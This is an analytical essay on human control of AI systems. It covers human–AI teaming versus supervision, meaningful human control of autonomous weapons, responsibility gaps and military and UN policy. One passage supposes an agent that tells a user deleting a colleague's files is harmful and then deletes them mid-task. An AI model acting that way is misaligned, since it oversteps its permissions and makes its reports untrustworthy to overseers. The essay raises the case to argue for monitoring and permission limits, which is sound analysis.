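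Van den Bosch and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test whether their measures could detect differences between designs, and they warn against drawing final conclusions about real hospitals. They also call agreement with guidelines a weak measure of normative control, since a system can follow the rules by coincidence. Still, later studies of teaming could use the same three measures alongside accuracy to see when a team becomes more accurate but does worse on those measures, or the reverse.

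### The premises of 2023 in late 2026

Tsamados and colleagues list a lack of reasoning and planning among the limitations of foundation models, but this is out of date. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires planning. The claim that these systems have enough autonomy to count as teammates had little support in 2023 but has much more now. An agent that can reorganise a long task when something goes wrong can probably also take over a colleague's share of it.

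The same progress weakens another premise. Tsamados and colleagues expected that using these systems would regularly involve people, who would keep prompting them and checking each output. An agent that works alone for hours needs far less human involvement. For people to contribute continuously, someone now has to design the work that way, and an organisation that bought the agent to save labour may not want to. Long tasks also make it harder for a human supervisor or teammate to keep up with what the agent is doing.

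Early users of such agents talked about control in terms closer to supervision. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* analyses Reddit discussions from January and early February 2026, including a forum for people who run their own agents with a program called OpenClaw. About 55% of the discussion in that forum concerned human control and oversight. These users mostly took control to mean permissions, limits on what an agent could do, and ways to undo its mistakes. The figure depends on one analyst's decisions about which topics counted as oversight, and forum posts show what people worry about but not how often they approve an agent's actions or interrupt it.

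A harder question about communication and commitment is whether a capable agent's statements predict its behaviour. When asked, an agent might say that deleting a colleague's files would be harmful, then delete them halfway through a long task to free up storage.

Such a gap would undermine shared representations. The person asked the agent about the boundary and received the right answer, but was wrong to rely on it. Commitment is a little more useful because, as Tsamados and colleagues argue, a broken commitment is still a warning sign. But someone has to watch what the agent does, not just read what it reports, which is monitoring in Sheridan's sense. Denying the agent permission to delete files would have protected the files whatever it answered.

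## Responsibility and meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

Tsamados and colleagues hold that people's responsibility for an AI system should match their real ability to control it. If the system takes over so much that an operator can no longer follow or correct it, the operator's authority and responsibility should shrink. They also warn of moral disengagement, in which operators who no longer feel they cause a result stop treating it as their concern. They say that legal and ethical decisions need a morally accountable party, which a machine can't be.

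The experiments on people's sense of agency give some support to the warning about disengagement. But feeling less responsible doesn't make a person less responsible. Someone who approves an attack without thinking, for example, may feel detached from it because they neglected their job.

These principles create a problem for teams. Suppose an officer and an AI agent use a drone to look for enemy rocket launchers. As the workload grows, the officer hands vehicle identification to the agent and takes over coordination with nearby troops. The agent labels a farm truck as a launcher, and the officer orders a strike based on that label, which kills two farmers.

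The officer had little chance to check the label, so should bear less responsibility for it. The agent made the mistake but can't bear responsibility. The commander who approved the team didn't know that the officer would hand over identification that evening, because the strict definition of teaming requires roles to change without a fixed plan. The agent's developer had never heard of the operation. The result may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The state is still responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, but that doesn't settle whether any individual deserves blame.

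Tsamados and colleagues don't say who should answer for unlawful harm caused by a team's joint action. They describe control as the product of "collaborative agency". A person and a machine may well produce control together, but only the person can be held to account. Supervision at least assigns responsibility to someone, though possibly to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

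### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard had already argued in a 2022 article that people can close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility in advance. Those who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon would accept moral responsibility for whatever it does, including effects that nobody intended or could predict. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit" because these people hope that nothing unforeseen goes wrong but accept the blame if it does. They must accept this responsibility freely and as individuals, not as holders of an office.

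Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, sets out the gambit's conditions. The people deciding must understand the weapon and be able to assess how predictable it is. They must weigh risks against benefits before using it, and their institution must have ways to find and correct mistakes and audit the whole process. Taddeo and Blanchard also think the gambit is permissible only for non-lethal weapons, such as those meant to disable equipment.

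The gambit is in tension with the later principle that responsibility should match ability, because it requires people to take responsibility for behaviour they can't predict. The two are compatible if the relevant ability is control over the decision to use the weapon. But in that case, the people who made that decision aren't less responsible just because they can't follow what the weapon does next.

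The gambit also doesn't settle the case of the farm truck, because the strike was lethal and the officer ordered it, while Taddeo and Blanchard were writing about weapons that attack without anyone's intervention. If an army extended the gambit to teams, it would also have to account for soldiers who join a team under orders and so haven't freely accepted responsibility.

Chomanski doubts that armed forces would make the gambit mean much in practice. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on the US military justice system, which relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders decide whether a case goes to trial. An officer who lost the gambit might therefore be called responsible but face no consequences.

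The Kabul strike suggests that identifying a responsible person achieves little if their institution won't hold them to account. This applies whether the person supervises an AI system or works with it as a teammate. The strike didn't use an autonomous weapon, so it offers little evidence about the responsibility gap itself.

### From a campaign slogan to a theory

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. According to Wood (2026), a philosopher who studies military technology, Moyes wanted the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons by requiring such control over "individual attacks". Human Rights Watch made a similar demand in 2016. It argued that control over an operation as a whole was not enough and that only a ban could guarantee the control it wanted.

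Many governments found the phrase "meaningful human control" easier to accept than a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, suggest that this was partly because people can understand the phrase without technical knowledge, which gave states a common language. But the campaigners had said little about what made control meaningful.

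Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied a theory with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A drone that turns back when civilians appear, because its commander wants to protect them, tracks that reason. A drone that turns back only when its battery is low doesn't.
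- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand both the system and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned these conditions into four properties that engineers could work towards, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as examples:

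1. People define the situations in which the system may operate, including the moral limits, and the AI stays within them.
2. People and AI agents have compatible pictures of the task, their roles and each other's abilities.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. The system's actions have explicit links to decisions by people who know that they are responsible for them.

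The third property adds an order to the matching principle, under which nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager who has the final say on hiring but just signs off on an AI system's list has authority without much ability.

For the fourth property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to log decisions about design, policy and use, so that an investigator can trace an outcome back to the people behind it. They acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. Such logs would make a team with changing roles much easier to investigate. In the case of the farm truck, an investigator could use them to find out when the officer handed over the task of identification and who had allowed such handovers, but not whether the officer should have known better.

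### Is it a type of supervision?

Tsamados and colleagues classify meaningful human control as a type of supervisory control. This fits the campaigners' version fairly well, since a person who must control each attack has to be there to authorise or stop it. It also fits the common practice of discussing meaningful human control in terms of humans in, on or out of the loop.

A requirement of live monitoring doesn't fit the two conditions, because neither mentions it. Designers can build a system that responds to the right reasons, and a commander who understands the system can decide where to send it. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven did doubt that autonomous weapons could meet the tracking condition. According to Wood, they doubted it because such weapons couldn't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the moral features of their surroundings. A supervisor might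 compensate for those faults, but a narrower mission might too.

The classification also conflicts with the rest of the 2024 review. Tsamados and colleagues present supervision as a way to control a system during deployment, but they say meaningful human control applies before, during and after deployment. They also note that some advocates of meaningful human control want to prevent the deployment of certain weapons, in which case there would be no deployed system to supervise.

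Some of the theory is closer to teaming. The second property is nearly the same as the shared representations that Tsamados and colleagues require of a team, and they quote Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues on the subject. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also recommend shared control for situations that change quickly, meaning that a person and a machine act together on the same task and neither has sole authority.

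It makes more sense to treat meaningful human control as a standard, and supervision and teaming as two ways of trying to meet it. The faults of supervision then don't count against the standard, and a team has to meet it too. Tsamados and colleagues are more convincing when they complain that protocols based on the idea don't specify how much training an operator needs or how predictable a system must be. The four properties don't set those thresholds either.

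### Responsibility without live oversight

Wood argues that people can meaningfully control even a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also limit how far it flies, how long it stays active and which signals it must detect before it attacks.

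If the weapon still hits a bulldozer, the commander is responsible for taking a known risk. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that people need to be in the policy loop. A rule that required direct control of every attack would also prohibit some existing anti-missile defences, which often work without a human in or on the loop.

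Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict as well. A thermostat can't detect that a colleague who is coming to visit has a medical condition and needs a warmer room, but its owner still controls it. If the room is too cold, the owner has failed morally without losing control. The example counts against requiring every controlled device to respond to moral reasons, but it is less convincing for weapons, because a commander may have no chance to correct a setting before someone dies.

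Wood's argument makes a stronger case that people are responsible for autonomous weapons than that they control them. Wood says that people can control a weapon without controlling its outcomes, whereas Tsamados and colleagues define operational control as ensuring that a system is safe and lawful. If the anti-tank weapon kills a farmer, operational control has failed by their definition, even though it may be clear who is to blame.

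Wood's argument also depends on the people deploying the weapon acting in good faith and knowing it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and it excludes weapons that learn in the field. These conditions are easier to meet with a narrow anti-tank weapon than with a foundation model, which can behave in far more ways than a commander could anticipate.

Wood is more worried about some systems that only give advice. A person can use a machine to extend their will, as with the anti-tank weapon, or can offload their will onto it. AI systems that recommend targets encourage offloading, because the person sees the machine's recommendation first and may trust it more than their own judgement. Wood accepts that good design and training can reduce this problem, but on this view the officer who struck the farm truck may have had less meaningful control than a commander who launches an unsupervised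 weapon within tight limits. If that is right, keeping a person involved throughout could make responsibility less clear than having no one supervise the weapon after launch.

### Keeping moral decisions with people

Military researchers have tried to design teams that avoid this. In the TNO chapter *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues agree that supervision is inadequate for advanced AI, partly because it gives people the dull job of acting as a failsafe. But they treat meaningful human control as the goal of teaming. They say people must make every moral decision, which they define as any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made.

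Van Diggelen and colleagues' main tool is a set of patterns for dividing work between people and machines. Suppose a drone is surveying an area at low altitude and civilians appear. In one pattern, a person notices them, takes over and decides whether a thorough search matters more than the civilians' privacy. In another, the person decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. Deciding beforehand gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore prefer that people make moral decisions early where possible and adjust them during the mission.

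The researchers tested an early version of their approach with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission with a dog-shaped robot. Some of the soldiers thought meaningful human control was important but didn't want it to increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Their impressions illustrate the problem teaming is meant to solve, but a simulation with eight people can't show that the patterns work.

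This approach would have changed the farm truck case. Deciding that a vehicle is a target affects human lives, so the officer could have asked the agent for advice but could not have handed over the decision. Roles could still change for navigation or communications. This one fixed division of labour is a sensible exception to the 2024 review's strict definition of teaming.

It is hard to decide when a machine has made a moral decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that a guided torpedo just carries out its crew's decision, but they are less sure about an uncrewed boat with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. They concede that there is no clear boundary. At one point they rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would exclude the advice that one of their own patterns allows.

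Bode (2025), a professor of international relations, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a better division of labour can't solve the whole problem. In Bode's account, people and AI working together have "distributed agency": the ability to choose and act arises from their interaction. A person who receives a ranked list of targets with seconds to respond may make the final choice, but the list and the deadline have already shaped it. Bode points out that a military operation may involve many such interactions at once, across connected systems.

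Bode cites Tsamados and colleagues twice, first to support the point that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee real control, and then to support a call for armed forces to acknowledge that human–machine teams are new entities. But Bode is less hopeful than they are, and expects time pressure, data overload and automation bias to shift the balance towards machines, while international law still depends on human accountability. Western armed forces tend to assume that people will stay in charge and that the strengths of humans and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses.

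Bode recommends that armed forces map the balance of agency between person and machine for each task, decide where a shift towards the machine is unacceptable, and write guidelines accordingly. A shift may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets. The advice is useful but doesn't explain how a court should divide blame within a team, a question that becomes harder if agency really is spread between a person and a machine.

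A team could also end up with the machine in charge. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many military teams a machine will choose the goals and people will do the physical work. They call these teams minotaurs, in contrast to the common image of a human–machine team as a centaur, with a human head and an animal body. They think AI is better at identifying targets and setting priorities than robots are at crossing mud, clearing buildings or loading weapons. They compare such teams to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to collect and where to find it.

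A machine can end up in command without anyone deciding to put it there. Soldiers may start by taking its advice, then find that ignoring it puts their comrades at risk, so the advice in effect becomes an order. The strict definition of teaming allows this because it requires roles to change but doesn't require a person to lead. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold someone further up the chain of command responsible for the results. A victim's family would then know who was legally responsible, but that person might have had little control over what happened.

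Their prediction is strongest for ground and naval warfare, where physical work is difficult to automate. They also acknowledge that it depends on who counts as part of the team, since an AI squad leader may direct soldiers while a human officer commands the AI. The officer still needs enough time and information to refuse a bad plan.

### What the official rules require

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood reports that the 2023 version also requires systems that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback and procedures for switching functions on and off. These features would help a supervisor or a teammate. But the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so it doesn't require someone to supervise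 every attack, and people can exercise judgement when they decide to use the weapon.

The UK is more explicit about the options. Its 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean live supervision or limits set on the system in advance. A 2018 Ministry of Defence concept note, which Bode quotes, also promotes human–machine teaming and calls for operators to be able to vary how actively they control a system. This comes close to the strict definition of teaming, but the note describes an ambition and isn't binding.

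NATO's 2021 principles for using AI require clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The second requirement is closer to supervision than to teaming, since someone or something has to notice the behaviour in time. But it doesn't require a person to watch continuously, and it would allow human-AI teaming.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, their expert group had a mandate to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By 2025 the group's draft had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests that some states found the older phrase too political.

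The 2025 draft kept much of the underlying idea. Under it, a weapon's effects should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it, which recalls the tracing condition. But the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will reported that, in consultations before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that the new text lacked agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that don't allow for meaningful human control or its newer equivalent.

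The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had already counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

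A delegate at the September session noted that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 was to set the mandate for further work, according to a United Nations transcript. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" doesn't itself require supervision or rule out teaming. If any eventual rules keep the phrase, their effect will depend largely on whether they specify which situations need a person who can stop an attack and which need only limits set beforehand.
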